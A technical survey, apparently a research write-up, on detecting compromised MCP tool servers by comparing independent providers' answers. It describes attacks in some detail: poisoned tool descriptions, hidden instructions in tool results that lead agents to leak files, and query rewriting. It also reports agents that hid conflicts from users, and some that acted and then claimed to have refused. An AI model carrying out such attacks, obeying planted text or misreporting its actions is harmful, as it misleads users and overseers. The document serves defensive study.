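# Detecting compromised tool servers in LLM agent systems by comparing independent providers

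## Tool servers and the ways a compromise shows

A large language model (LLM) agent is a program in which a language model works through a task by calling other software. The model only produces text, so it needs tools to look up a share price, search a mailbox or run a command. Tool servers are the programs that provide these tools. Some run on the user's machine, while others run on computers belonging to a company or a single volunteer the user has never dealt with. The agent acts on what these servers return, so an attacker who controls one can feed it false data that arrives on time and in the right format.

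One defence is to send the same request to two or more servers run by different parties and treat a disagreement between their answers as a warning. Nobody appears to have published a test of the full defence against compromised agent tools, so the evidence for it comes from tests of its parts and from older systems built on the same idea. Whether it can help depends first on where in a tool call the attacker interferes.

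### How a tool call travels

Most agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard developed by the AI company Anthropic. It gives AI applications a common way to connect to outside tools and data, so developers don't have to write custom code for each new database or service (Infosecurity Magazine, *MCP Is Creating Major Governance Gaps, Researchers Warn*). In *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) divide the MCP ecosystem into hosts, registries and servers. A host is the application in which the agent runs, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Cursor. It contains a component called the client, which communicates with each server. Registries are catalogues where people find servers.

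When the client connects, it asks the server for its tools with a tools/list request. The server replies with descriptions, which the client adds to the model's context, the text from which the model produces its next output (Trail of Bits, *Jumping the line*). Every tool's entry has the same elements, which *Les Dissonances* (Li, Cui, Liao et al., 2025) lists as a name, a description of when and how to use the tool, a definition of the arguments it accepts, and an entry function, the code that does the work. The model reads the first three but does not need the code, and with a remote server neither the model nor the user ever sees it.

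Suppose the user now asks for yesterday's closing price of a share. The model picks a suitable tool and fills in the arguments, here a ticker symbol and a date. The client sends the call to the server, which runs its function and returns the result through the client into the model's context. The model then answers the user or makes another call. One tool's output often becomes part of the next tool's input, so a false value early in a task can affect every later step.

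The model has no separate channel for trusted text. AI Central's *The Model Context Problem* points out that the model reads tool descriptions just as it reads the user's prompt. Traffic between the client and the server is easier to police, because the client can record the parameters it sends and the responses it receives. The security company Noma Security stresses this advantage in a paper covered by Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026). A defender can therefore intercept a response before the model reads it.

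### Routes to a compromise

Some servers are hostile from their first release, and getting one into circulation takes little effort. Researchers at Ox Security, a software-security vendor, placed a test server in nine of the 11 marketplaces they tried, according to the Russian magazine Хакер's *В MCP нашли критическую уязвимость, но в Anthropic называю ее «ожидаемым поведением»* (2026). Their submission contained no real malware, so a scan for known malicious code would have found nothing. The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) reports that a separate Ox survey of 15,465 indexed servers found no marketplace vetting. A user's trial run may not expose an attack either. Li and colleagues assume an attacker whose tool does the useful job it advertises, but whose malicious part sits on a remote machine and runs only when a condition the attacker chose is met.

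A benign server can also become malicious through an update. In 2018 the maintainer of event-stream, a popular package on the JavaScript registry npm, handed it over to a stranger, who added code to steal from cryptocurrency wallets. Archestra's *Every 10th MCP server is one person* cites the case as a precedent for MCP. Fixing the version number offers less protection than it seems to. Help Net Security's *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (2026) reports that one "pinned" server in the lab of the security company Corelight ran with 15 different sets of underlying packages in five weeks. It adds that a hijacked release may be live for only minutes or hours. An inspection a day later may therefore find a clean package.

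In other cases, attackers compromise a package without the publisher's consent. In 2021, a thief used a stolen npm token to put a cryptocurrency miner in the package ua-parser-js, and it reached every automated build that installed the package over a few hours. MCP servers are distributed through the same registries, and *Package security problems for AI agents* (2026) argues that the problem of hijacked maintainer accounts applies directly to them. Often there is only one account to steal. In a study by the company Island, 84% of the MCP packages with a known maintainer count listed a single maintainer or publisher identity, SecurityBrief US reports.

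The attacker may also break into the machine that runs the published package instead of altering the package itself. Ox Security says that a weakness in how MCP software starts local servers let its researchers run commands on six live services at real companies. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that Anthropic did not consider this a vulnerability because the user has to approve the change. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* found security issues in 5,832 of 9,695 servers, about 60%. Some servers will never be fixed. Help Net Security's *AI coding agents are installing MCP servers that will never be patched* (2026) describes abandoned reference servers with four high-severity flaws, one of which lets a planted instruction run any command on the user's machine. Developers and their agents have downloaded deprecated packages of this kind more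 than 17.3 million times since July 2025, though nobody has yet seen an attacker exploit the flaws. An easier method is to buy an abandoned server's address. Over 2% of the 5,095 server hostnames that Ox examined no longer led anywhere, and some were for sale, which would let a buyer impersonate the original server.

These routes differ a great deal for an investigator. After an update or an account theft, the investigator can compare the bad release with an older, clean one. After a break-in at the host, the public code is still clean, so reading it reveals nothing. The user of a remote server sees none of this. In *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, Matsuoka (2026) similarly observes of agents in general that attacks planted in quite different places can leave the same trace of tool calls but need different remedies. A check that looks only at answers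 has to rely on what the compromised server does, regardless of how it was compromised.

### What a compromised server can do

| Effect | What happens | Could a second provider's answer expose it? |
|---|---|---|
| False return value | The server returns wrong data in the right format | Yes, if the other provider answers correctly from a source of its own |
| Omitted result | The server leaves items out, or reports that it found nothing | Yes, if the other provider covers the same ground |
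| Instructions hidden in a result | Text aimed at the model travels along with the data | Often, if the comparison comes before the model reads either answer |
| Altered tool description | The attack text sits in the server's list of tools | No, because the harm needs no answer |
| Hidden side effect | The server does its job and something else besides | No, because the answer is correct |

The "yes" in the first row holds only if the original request reaches both providers before any other tool has handled it. In one experiment in *Les Dissonances*, Li and colleagues wrote a tool that offered to format queries for an existing YouTube search tool, and agents called it just before each search. When a query mentioned a certain presidential candidate, the attackers' server replaced it with a search about a scandal involving that candidate. If an agent sent the altered query to two independent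 video-search providers, both would answer it honestly and their answers would match. Comparison would miss the attack because the query was changed before either provider received it. This weakness is common. The team's automated attack could insert itself next to at least 75% of 66 real tools from two widely used agent frameworks, and could then pollute the results of 68% of those.

Omissions can also happen in two ways. If a monitoring server drops a security alert from its list, comparing the list with a second monitoring server's will reveal the missing entry. Trail of Bits describes a variant in which the attacker's text instructs the model to suppress the alert. Both servers then return complete lists and the model drops the alert afterwards, so comparing the lists cannot detect the omission.

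Whether comparing providers can expose hidden instructions depends on where the text came from. In the ContextCrush attack, a developer asked a coding agent for help, and the agent fetched documentation from a poisoned library on the service Context7. The documentation contained hidden instructions to read local files and paste them into a GitHub issue that the attacker controlled. A clean copy from another provider would have lacked those instructions. In ForcedLeak, the attacker typed the instructions into a web form, and they ended up in a customer record at the software company Salesforce. Two servers that both read that record would return the same poisoned text, so comparing them would not reveal the attack. Help Net Security describes both cases.

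An altered tool description can do harm before the malicious tool has returned any output to compare. Trail of Bits wrote a description claiming that the user's operating system was a close relative of Linux on which every command needs a special prefix. The prefix actually let anyone read and change the user's home directory. Claude Desktop and the other applications in the test followed the instruction while using other tools, and never called the malicious one. AI Central reports that MCPTox, an August 2025 benchmark, tested 20 agents with 1,312 attacks of this kind, and that 72.8% of them succeeded against the most susceptible model, OpenAI's o1-mini. That model is now old, so the figure doesn't show how current models behave.

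Side effects are even harder to see from outside. For example, MCProtect's *State of MCP Security* reports that the package postmark-mcp delivered its users' email normally but also sent a copy of each message to the attacker.

### The Ox Security component study

Ox Security's *Plug and Pray* report bears on how much a user can find out about a server without comparing its answers to anything. Between July and October 2026, the company analysed 542,207 open-source components and tracked suspicious ones in four ecosystems: npm, its Python counterpart PyPI, MCP servers, and agent skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Ox could identify a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. It found that 67% of the servers ran on infrastructure under the publisher's control, where no outsider can verify which code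 is running. It also found that 82% were malicious in the first version it observed, so there was no clean version for comparison.

The magazine does not state what the last two percentages are shares of. It ties only two other results to "flagged" servers, of which 22% contained prompt injection or tool poisoning (text planted to steer the model) and 16% ran code during installation or import. The 82% makes sense only as a share of servers that Ox had already judged malicious or suspicious, because otherwise more than four in five MCP servers would be hostile, and no other evidence suggests that. VirusTotal's *What 17,845 GitHub Repos Taught Us About Malicious MCP Servers* (2025), a preliminary audit, flagged nearly 8% as possibly built for harm. The 67% could describe either group. If it covers all servers, most users of MCP depend on code they cannot check, but if it covers only the flagged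 ones, it describes where attackers prefer to host.

The label is also loose. At most 38% of the flagged servers showed either of the two behaviours that the magazine lists, so Ox must have flagged the rest for other reasons. Automated verdicts in this field also have a poor record. *MCP server security scores are review prompts, not verdicts* (Schipper, 2026) discusses a July 2026 study which found that existing scanners rated 96.89% of servers as risky and concluded that those signals were unreliable. "First observed version" means the first that Ox saw, which may not be the first that existed. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight than the fact that some servers have no clean earlier version and no readable code.

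### Two providers and one question

Security teams usually judge software by who published it, what code it runs and whether anyone has altered it. These checks fail for a remote tool server. The publisher may be unknown. The code runs on a machine that the user cannot inspect, and even if the publisher posts source code, nothing proves that the server runs it. Detecting alterations requires a known good version for comparison. Trail of Bits recommends "trust on first use", in which the client records a server's tool descriptions at the first connection and raises an alarm if they change later. This can catch a hostile update, but if the server was hostile from the start, the client will record the hostile descriptions as the trusted version. Running the server in isolation limits the damage it can do but doesn't show whether its answers are true.

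That leaves the server's answers, and the user needs a second answer to compare each one against. In the share price example, the client sends the same ticker and date to two servers run by separate companies. One returns 41.20 and the other 14.20. A component between the servers and the model, the comparator, detects the mismatch and withholds both numbers. It doesn't need access to either server's code or a record of its past behavior. It also tests the answer the agent is about to act on, which matters when a compromised server behaves well until it receives a question the attacker has chosen.

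Adding a second provider also makes it harder for an attacker to return a false price undetected. With a single server, the price only has to look plausible, but now it has to match a second price that the attacker does not control.

A mismatch shows that at least one of the two answers does not fit the question as the user meant it. It does not show which one, or that a server is compromised, because the cause may be a software fault or a price from a different stock exchange. Matching answers can also be wrong. Two servers under one operator count as a single provider, since whoever controls that operator controls both answers. Two unrelated companies may still buy their prices from the same data supplier, and if someone corrupts the supplier's figures, both will pass on the same wrong number and the comparator will accept it.

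## How agents handle false and conflicting tool results

In the share price example, the comparator withheld both numbers before the model read either. A simpler design would omit the comparator and rely on the model to detect wrong results. Several research groups tested this approach in 2026 by giving agents false or contradictory tool output. They altered or staged the results themselves rather than using a server that an attacker had taken over, but the model is in the same position either way because it receives only what the call returns.

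### A wrong answer from a tool that worked

*When Tools Silently Lie* (Tao and Yin, 2026) introduces ToxicBench, a benchmark for agents that analyse data. The agent gets a question about a small table, such as which store had the highest revenue, and tools to read the table and calculate with it. A proxy between the tools and the agent lets each tool run normally, then edits its result. For example, the table shows that Store B took $450,000, but the agent reads that Store A did. The call succeeds and the amount looks reasonable. The table never changes, so the agent can still recover the right answer by going back to the rows.

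Some edits change numbers, for instance by multiplying a total by a fixed factor. Others change what the numbers mean, for example by swapping a trial's treatment and control groups, supplying an outdated definition of a column, or returning rows that look relevant but support the wrong conclusion. Every task runs once with unaltered tool results and once with the proxy active, and the difference in scores measures how much the edits hurt performance.

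Tao and Yin ran 118 of these tasks with a GPT model from OpenAI in three widely used agent frameworks.

| Framework | Success with honest tools | Success with altered results | Runs that an altered result reached | Of those runs, false answer adopted without any check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | 99% | 67% | 86% | 38% |
| smolagents | 98% | 59% | 74% | 53% |
| AutoGen | 92% | 66% | 86% | 27% |

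Success fell by 26 to 39 percentage points. This understates the effect on agents that received a false result, because the success rate includes the 14% to 26% of runs in which the agent never made a call that the proxy could alter.

Other models had the same problem to different degrees. On a subset of 34 numerical tasks, success fell in all nine combinations of three models and three frameworks. OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini on LangGraph dropped from 100% to 32%, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on smolagents dropped only from 97% to 85%. The tables had between four and 12 rows, so an agent could have checked its answer by reading the whole table. Checking would probably be no easier in a real job.

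Agents' success also depended on the kind of error. They succeeded 96% of the time when the proxy exchanged the meanings of two columns, but only half the time when it scaled a total. Checking whether a figure falls in a sensible range won't catch swapped labels, because the amount is genuine and only its owner is wrong.

### Why asking again sometimes worked

Tao and Yin compared three ways of having an agent check its answer, using the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 on the same 118 tasks. With altered tool results and a single run, the agent succeeded on 89% of tasks. Running the whole task again from scratch and keeping the second answer raised success to 100%. Giving the second run the first answer as an untrusted claim to check against the source data resulted in 90% success, and adding a checklist of units, filters, labels and similar points raised that to 97%.

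A plain repeat matched or beat a deliberate check mostly because the proxy, in this part of the study, altered the first suitable result and then stopped. The second run could therefore read unaltered data whether or not it had been told to be suspicious. The scoring may also partly explain why the untrusted-claim method did poorly. On 20 tasks that human graders reviewed, the automatic scorer gave that method 80%, while the humans gave it 100%, the same as the plain repeat. A second look at unaltered data is enough to explain the gain in the 118-task results, so they don't show that verification instructions are useless.

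The second look also took time. On tasks with altered results, a single run averaged 16.9 seconds, compared with 35.9 seconds for the plain repeat, 33.6 for the untrusted-claim check and 39.8 for the version with the checklist.

A compromised server can keep returning false answers after the first, so Tao and Yin ran a more controlled experiment in which they set the result of the repeated query. They wrote 24 questions about three public data sets, on penguins, cars and bicycle hire. In the first stage, the agent received a false figure for each question and adopted it every time. In the second stage, some runs started with no memory of the first, while others received the full transcript and a request to review it. Every run then received a new result for the same query, either the true result or an altered one. They ran each question twice in each arm.

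With unaltered results, all 48 retries and 47 of 48 reviews were correct. The one failure was a review that kept requesting pages of raw data until it reached its limit on model requests. With altered results, none of the 48 retries or 48 reviews were correct.

Those zeros are more serious because the agents could still have found the correct answer. The proxy altered only the figure that the question asked for. It left the raw rows and other calculations intact, so an agent that doubted a mean could have computed it from a sum and a count. Tao and Yin had also warned the agents that tool output might be inaccurate. Yet no run that received the altered figure in the second stage completed an alternative query like this, and the agents treated repeating the call as checking it. The test was narrow, with one small model, a prescribed first call and at most six model requests per stage. A stronger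 agent with more freedom might look further.

In the same experiment, agents handled incomplete tampering better. The tool reported each figure three times, once as a number and twice as text. When the proxy altered only the number, 20 of 24 first-stage answers were still right, because the correct figure remained in the text. When it altered all three copies, as an attacker who runs the server could, none of the first-stage answers were right.

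Tao and Yin then let the proxy alter results repeatedly, with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% for each suitable result. They ran 131 tasks with each of the three two-run methods at each setting, 1,572 runs in all. In 101 runs, the agent made a fresh, relevant check and still adopted the false answer. That is about 6% of all runs, or 10% of the 1,054 in which an altered result reached the agent. In 78 of the 101, every check had also returned an altered result. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but an automatic search could find the correct answer in only one of those. So the agents had mostly not discarded good evidence.

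ToxicBench cannot show how well comparing providers would work, because none of its tasks has a second provider. Every check reads the same tables through the same software. The closest test was a small trial in which the agent declined to answer if two runs disagreed. On 20 numerical tasks, the agent never adopted a false answer unchecked, but it succeeded only 65% of the time with honest tools, compared with 90% and 95% for two policies that sometimes rechecked instead. Runs with honest tools probably disagreed often enough to cause needless refusals. The policy compared the agent's finished answers, which are likely to vary more than the raw tool results a comparator would use.

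### A second reader of the same output

Some systems add a verifier, a second model that checks the first model's answer against the tool output. This can catch an agent that misreads its tools, but it's much less useful when the output itself is misleading. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) reports this problem in a research assistant used by the Pilsudski Institute, a historical archive in New York.

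The problems in this system came from the formatter, the code that turns a tool's internal result into the text a model reads. Nobody had attacked the system, and its searches ran correctly. A search for documents from 1920 matched 4,772 records, but the tool fetched at most 20 and reported "Found 20 document(s)". Another tool reported that it had searched the full text of a document after reading only the first million characters. An early draft of the same tool also presented estimated page numbers as exact, but a code review caught this before release. Documents and page scans had separate numbering systems that looked identical, and an agent once cited the wrong item by using a document number as a scan number.

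To isolate the effect of the wording, Jeffries wrote one false answer for each test case, for example that the archive held exactly 20 documents from 1920. Three verifier models judged each answer twice, first with the incomplete wording and then with wording that disclosed the limit. For the problems with search limits, result counts and estimates, the verifiers accepted the false answer all 90 times with the incomplete wording and rejected it all 90 times with the complete wording. Clearer labels helped less with the confusion over numbering systems, reducing acceptance only from 18 of 30 to 14 of 30.

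The verifiers may have been doing what Jeffries asked, which was to say whether the tool output supported the answer. To test this, he had two verifiers judge each of 46 false answers that agents had actually written, varying the question and the evidence.

| Question to the verifier | Accepted, tool output only | Accepted, missing facts added |
|---|---|---|
| Does the output support the answer? | 88 of 92 | 56 of 92 |
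| Is the answer correct? | 90 of 92 | 0 of 92 |

Asking a better question did not help on its own. The verifiers rejected every false answer only when they also had facts from outside the tool output.

These rates come from one system and from cases that Jeffries picked because they were troublesome, so they don't measure how common such formatters are. The agents also had only one tool result and could not search further. The complete wording often included instructions for handling the disclosure, so some of the improvement may come from those instructions. The main result is still hard to dispute, because a verifier that reads only the tool's output cannot recover a fact the output omits. A hostile server could exploit this by dropping results and reporting the rest as complete.

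Together with ToxicBench, this supports a fairly firm rule that checking a result again helps only if the check uses different evidence. If an agent repeats the same call to a compromised server, or has a second model read the first result, the attacker still controls everything the check depends on. A server run by another operator can provide evidence the attacker doesn't control. In the archive case, a second search service with a different limit would have reported a different count, revealing the omission.

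More sources do not guarantee more independent evidence, though. In *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a third of 256 answers from a commercial search assistant cited several web pages that all traced back to one original source.

### Doubts that never reach the user

ToxicBench shows agents failing to find better evidence. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) examined what happens when the model already has better evidence, because it knows the answer or can work it out. They gave 14 models one of three tools and altered what the tool returned. The models answered factual questions with a web search, summarised documents with a second language model (a sub-agent), and did arithmetic by running code.

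The team rewrote the web search results to contain a chosen false answer. If the question was who the German chancellor is, for example, the false answer could be plausible (Olaf Scholz, a former chancellor) or unrelated ("11"). On average, the models repeated plausible false answers in 68.0% of runs and unrelated ones in 12.6%. With the other tools, they repeated plausible false answers in 40.1% of runs for the sub-agent and 35.5% for the code runner.

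An agent should rely on its tools for information it lacks, so these figures alone do not prove that it relies on them too much. Yang and colleagues therefore looked separately at questions that a model had answered correctly without any tool in at least two of three attempts. The plausible false result still replaced the right answer to these questions in 56.4% of search runs, 26.8% of sub-agent runs and 33.5% of code runs. For example, all 14 models correctly named Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth without tools, but several named Albert II after reading the altered search results.

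Most of the 14 models were small or mid-sized. Four larger models (GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6) also completed part of the search test. Each repeated the false answer about half the time and gave up a correct answer of its own in 33% to 40% of cases. They did better than the smaller models, but not well enough to go without another safeguard.

Errors also compounded across tools. Six models had to look up a fact and then calculate with it. With tools that returned correct results, they got more than 98% of these tasks right. When both tools returned plausible errors, accuracy fell to between 20% and 26%.

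The models sometimes gave false answers even when they appeared to have detected a problem, which is worrying for anyone who hopes to rely on their judgement. Many made extra tool calls when the results were false. The full reasoning before each answer was available for two reasoning models of the Qwen family. In the code runs where these models reported the tool's false number, their reasoning had mentioned a conflict 88% to 96% of the time and contained the correct value 64% to 73% of the time.

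Across the search and code tests, only 4.2% of the answers that repeated a false result included a warning. Most of those warnings came from one model, Muse Glimmer, and without it the figure is 1.5%. In search runs where Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the false answer, 63% of the available reasoning summaries mentioned a conflict, but none of the corresponding answers warned the user.

In ToxicBench, agents that got the right answer also rarely told the user about the error. Human graders reviewed 77 runs in which an altered result had reached the agent. The agent detected or checked the error and recovered the correct answer in 60 of them, but the final response mentioned a problem in only one of the 77. A user who gets a correct answer with no warning has no reason to stop using the bad server.

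Models seem to accept false results partly because they arrive through a tool call. Yang and colleagues gave six models the same false arithmetic results from two sources. The models adopted them 1.8% of the time when they came as information from the user and 40.2% of the time when they came from the code runner. The models also had different access to tools in the two conditions, so the comparison does not settle the cause, but it does show that the models could reject those numbers.

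### What instructions and labels can do

If a model can reject a false number, a better prompt might make it do so. Yang and colleagues tested three extra instructions on six models. The first was to compare tool results with the model's own knowledge and the limits of the task, the second was to verify conflicting results with further tool calls, and the third was to report conflicts and explain the answer. The table gives the average share of runs in which the model still adopted a plausible false result.

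| Extra instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code runner |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare with own knowledge | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| Verify with more tool calls | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Every instruction helped a little, but none came close to solving the problem. Telling the model to compare results with its own knowledge helped most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made the model doubt honest tools, and accuracy with correct search results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. The instruction to verify largely avoided this side effect, which is why Yang and colleagues prefer it. Its limited effect is consistent with the design of ToxicBench's code test, where the team altered every number the code runner printed, so a model that reran its code to verify a result got another false number.

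Labeling the altered search results helped even less. The models were told to take the labels into account, but they still adopted the false answer 70.3% of the time with a "low reliability" label, compared with 75.4% without a label. If a comparator finds a mismatch and only adds a caution when passing the answers on, the model may well use the false one anyway.

Retraining did not solve the problem. The most consistent method trained three models on pairs of responses, rewarding the one that resisted the false result, and lowered adoption of false results by at most 4.7 points. A simple classifier that read the models' internal activations could tell honest code results from altered ones almost perfectly. Pushing those activations gently in the direction that signals a false result made one model both less trusting and more accurate, but the strongest push made all three worse at using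 honest results. The models evidently encode the difference between true and false results, but nobody has yet found a dependable way to make their answers reflect it.

### When two tools contradict each other

In the cases so far, the model could check a false result only against its own knowledge. Sending the request to two providers would give it two conflicting results, which ought to make the problem easier to detect. The best evidence on how agents respond to such conflicts comes from *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that tests whether agents refrain from acting when they should.

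The benchmark contains 263 pairs of tasks, which agents carry out through MCP tools in simulated environments. The tasks in each pair are identical except for one change that makes it wrong to go ahead. In one altered task, a user asks for a briefing based on a policy document and wants confirmation that the approved version is from 2024. The file's metadata gives 2024, but the official registry gives 2025. The agent should stop and report the conflict, or ask the user which date is right. To score on a pair, an agent must complete the normal task and hold back on the altered one, so an agent that always acts or always refuses scores zero.

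Conflicting evidence was the hardest of the eight situations in the benchmark. The 17 models averaged 28%, and the best, Claude Opus 4.7, reached 40%. Success was 43 points higher on the normal versions of the tasks than on the altered ones, so the tasks themselves were not the difficulty. Even when a model had completed the normal version of a task, it responded properly to the conflict in the altered version only about 32% of the time, averaged across models. The average score was about 56% when a tool failed outright, apparently because agents can act on an open failure much more easily than on two successful results that contradict each other.

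An agent with a low score on conflicting evidence may have picked one version without comment or stalled without explaining why. Across all eight situations, agents held back properly in 59.9% of the runs where they should have. In 19.7% they went ahead as if nothing were wrong, in 17.8% they took no harmful action but never told the user about the problem, and in the remaining 2.6% they acted first and then claimed to have refused. In the situations that agents can discover only while working, which include conflicting evidence, 74% of the failures came after a tool result had already shown the agent the problem.

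These were ordinary inconsistencies in records, not ones planted by an attacker. Each model attempted each task once, and each category has only 30 to 39 pairs, so a gap of a few points between two models means little. Developers cannot count on the next model to fix the problem, because successive Claude and Gemini models got better at holding back, while successive GPT-5 and DeepSeek models got better at completing tasks but worse at holding back.

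Agents may also fail to mention a conflict because their output has no place for a remark. *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents* (2026) studied a different kind of conflict, between an agent's stored user preferences and its task instructions. In 1,383 runs, the models mentioned the conflict 5.1% of the time, stopped to ask 5.9% of the time and disclosed nothing 89.0% of the time. In 876 of the 887 runs where a model resolved the conflict by going straight to a tool call, it produced no accompanying text. An agent in the middle of a long task mostly produces tool calls, so if it favours one provider's answer over another's, the only trace may be a value in its next request.

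It is unclear what determines which conflicting tool result an agent accepts, and accuracy may have little to do with it. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, gave 14 open-weight models pairs of contradictory instructions within a single message. The models followed the first instruction between 72% and 95% of the time. Models may treat conflicting data differently from conflicting instructions. If they treat it similarly, an attacker could gain an advantage by making the compromised server answer faster, provided the system lists results in order of arrival.

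In these studies, models often notice that something is wrong but don't reliably stop or tell anyone. A design that gives the model both providers' answers and relies on it to object therefore depends on the weakest behaviour observed. Detecting disagreement should not be left to the model alone, since ordinary software can compare the answers on every call.

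## Comparing the answers step by step

When the agent makes a call, the comparator turns it into several, collects the replies and passes on a single result. It goes through the same steps each time:

1. Translate the request into the format that each provider accepts.
2. Send all the copies at nearly the same time.
3. Store each reply separately, outside the model's context.
4. Extract the fields that matter, such as a price and its date.
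5. Convert them to a canonical form, one standard way of writing each value.
6. Score how far the answers differ.
7. Release the answer, hold it back or escalate.

### Asking every provider the same question

Two providers rarely accept the same request. One weather server may require a city name, while another requires latitude and longitude. A small piece of code for each provider, called an adapter, can translate the request. Leaving the translation to the model is riskier. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) scored 33,583 recorded runs of agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. The prompts did not list each tool's arguments, and agents guessed wrong, for example by sending "duration" to a tool that expected "duration_minutes".

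A call with a wrong value in a valid format doesn't fail visibly the way a call with a wrong argument name does. Gurram replaced one argument in the agent's first call with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester for London, and the share of wrong final answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. An adapter with this kind of bug would make an honest provider look compromised, because the provider would be answering a different question.

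The adapters also have to start from the agent's original request, not a version that another tool has altered, as happened in the YouTube experiment by Li and colleagues.

An exchange rate can change between two requests sent a few seconds apart, so it helps to specify a time in the request. A request for the closing rate on October 6, unlike one for the latest rate, has only one right answer. The comparator also needs a deadline and a rule for what happens when a provider misses it. If it releases whichever answer has arrived, an attacker can get a false answer through unchecked by slowing down the honest server.

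### Keeping the replies apart

Pasting all the replies into one prompt and asking a model whether they agree would be simpler, but it would let a compromised server influence how the model reads the honest replies. The server could add that the other sources are out of date, or instruct the model to report a match.

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested separation on a closely related problem. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system searches for relevant passages and a model answers from them. An attacker may plant a false passage, for instance one claiming that the highest mountain is Mount Fuji. The paper's defence, RobustRAG, splits the passages into groups and has the model answer from each group alone, so a planted passage can corrupt only its own group's answer. A fixed procedure then combines the answers.

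The answers are free text, so a simple vote would not recognise "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" as the same answer. One version of RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer and counts each keyword at most once per answer, so repeating "Fuji" in a planted passage does not raise its count. The model then writes the final answer from the keywords that appeared in enough answers, without seeing the passages again. Another version adds up the probabilities the model gives each possible next token (a word or part of a word) across the groups of passages. No probability can exceed 1, which limits how much any group can contribute.

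These limits make it possible to prove that some answers will survive an attack. The simplest case is a multiple-choice question with one vote per passage. Suppose the attacker has planted *k'* passages. If the top answer among the honest passages leads the runner-up by more than *k'* votes, the planted passages cannot change the winner.

On RealtimeQA, a set of news questions, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked it, and 38% were provably safe whatever the attacker wrote. Ordinary RAG answered 69% correctly but could guarantee none. RobustRAG cut the success rate of two known attacks from over 90% to about 10%. Most tests used ten passages, one of them planted. The models tested (Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and GPT-3.5) are now old. Newer models would change the percentages but not the voting argument.

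Larger groups give the model more context for each answer but leave fewer separate answers to combine. If every passage is in one group, RobustRAG becomes ordinary RAG, and a single planted passage can control the result. A comparator that reads two providers' replies in one model call has the same weakness.

Tool results are often easier to handle than passages because a program can extract a value, such as a price, without a model reading the reply. If the replies are prose, a separate model call can extract the fields from each one, without access to tools or the other replies. Hidden instructions could then corrupt only the fields from the server that sent them.

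### Turning replies into comparable values

*Toolflation* (Tang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) extracted fields from real tools using fixed rules and no model. It tested ten data tools for Amazon and ten for Instagram, giving all ten tools on each platform the same 360 questions. Each question asked for one field of one product or account. The program located the product or account by its identifier, looked for the field under a list of possible names, and checked that the value was valid. It then recorded whether the tool delivered the field, found the product or account but not the field, did not find the product or account, or failed to run.

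A comparator needs these distinctions because honest tools differ widely in what they cover. All ten Amazon tools were presented as sources of Amazon data, but the best answered 92% of the questions, the next best answered 83%, and four answered none. Even the best two could therefore both answer at most 83% of the questions. An operator who picked two of the ten at random would have a two in three chance of including at least one that answered none.

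A missing answer is usually a gap in the provider's coverage, but it can also be a deliberate omission. To tell the difference, the comparator needs a record of what each provider normally returns.

The next step is to convert the extracted values to a common form. A rate of 1.0842 dollars per euro is the same as 0.9223 euros per dollar, but a program that compares the raw numbers will report a large difference. Gurram's scoring program ignored differences in case, spacing and accents, converted dates and times to one format, and treated a list of attendees as unordered. It also allowed temperatures to differ by one degree. Without the rule for times, the agents' measured accuracy fell from 46.8% to 44.1%. Gurram compared agents' answers with known correct values, not with a second provider's answers, but a program that compares providers would also report false differences without such a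 rule.

Some differences remain after conversion. Gurram could not settle whether a calendar event called "All Hands Meeting" was the same as "All Hands". Comparing event identifiers avoids the problem if both providers use the same ones. Accepting any roughly similar text is a poor solution. On the same 306 runs, Google's Gemini-2.0-Flash scored 63.4% under a loose rule that could accept an answer for sharing one early word with the reference text, but 5.6% when Gurram checked the tool calls and the values. The loose rule was especially unreliable because the reference texts described the task instead of giving the answer.

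When the values match, the comparator should pass the model only the fields it has compared. If it compares only the price and then forwards one server's whole reply, any hidden instructions elsewhere in that reply will still reach the model.

### When honest tools disagree

Even two routes to the same database can return different answers. *Silent Failures in Agent–Tool Interaction* (Singh, Gopalan and Narayanan, 2026) audited 15 scientific tools that agents reach through a collection called ToolUniverse, and confirmed 91 cases in which a call appeared to succeed but returned an incomplete or misleading result without warning. Of these, 52 arose in the underlying database's programming interface (API) and 25 in the wrapper, the server that passes requests to the database and reformats its replies.

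Missing data or fields were the most common issue, with 38 occurrences, followed by problems with search, filtering or ranking, with 20. For example, the API of BiGG Models, a database of metabolic models, returned no organism for one entry, although the database's website showed the organism in search results. A server that reads the API and one that reads the website would disagree about this entry even if neither was compromised. Another tool's search could not distinguish a molecule from a chemically modified version of it, so a provider with a stricter search would return a different list.

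Singh and colleagues selected tools whose documentation showed signs of possible failures, so the 91 cases don't show how often honest tools disagree in normal use. Although these alarms wouldn't point to a compromised server, some would still be useful, since a researcher may want to know that a list is incomplete even if nobody tampered with it.

### A measure for each kind of answer

The best way to score a difference depends on what the tool returns.

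| Kind of answer | Measure | What an attacker could still get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed file | Whether the hashes are identical | A bad file that every provider has copied |
| Number | Difference as a share of the larger value | An error smaller than the tolerance |
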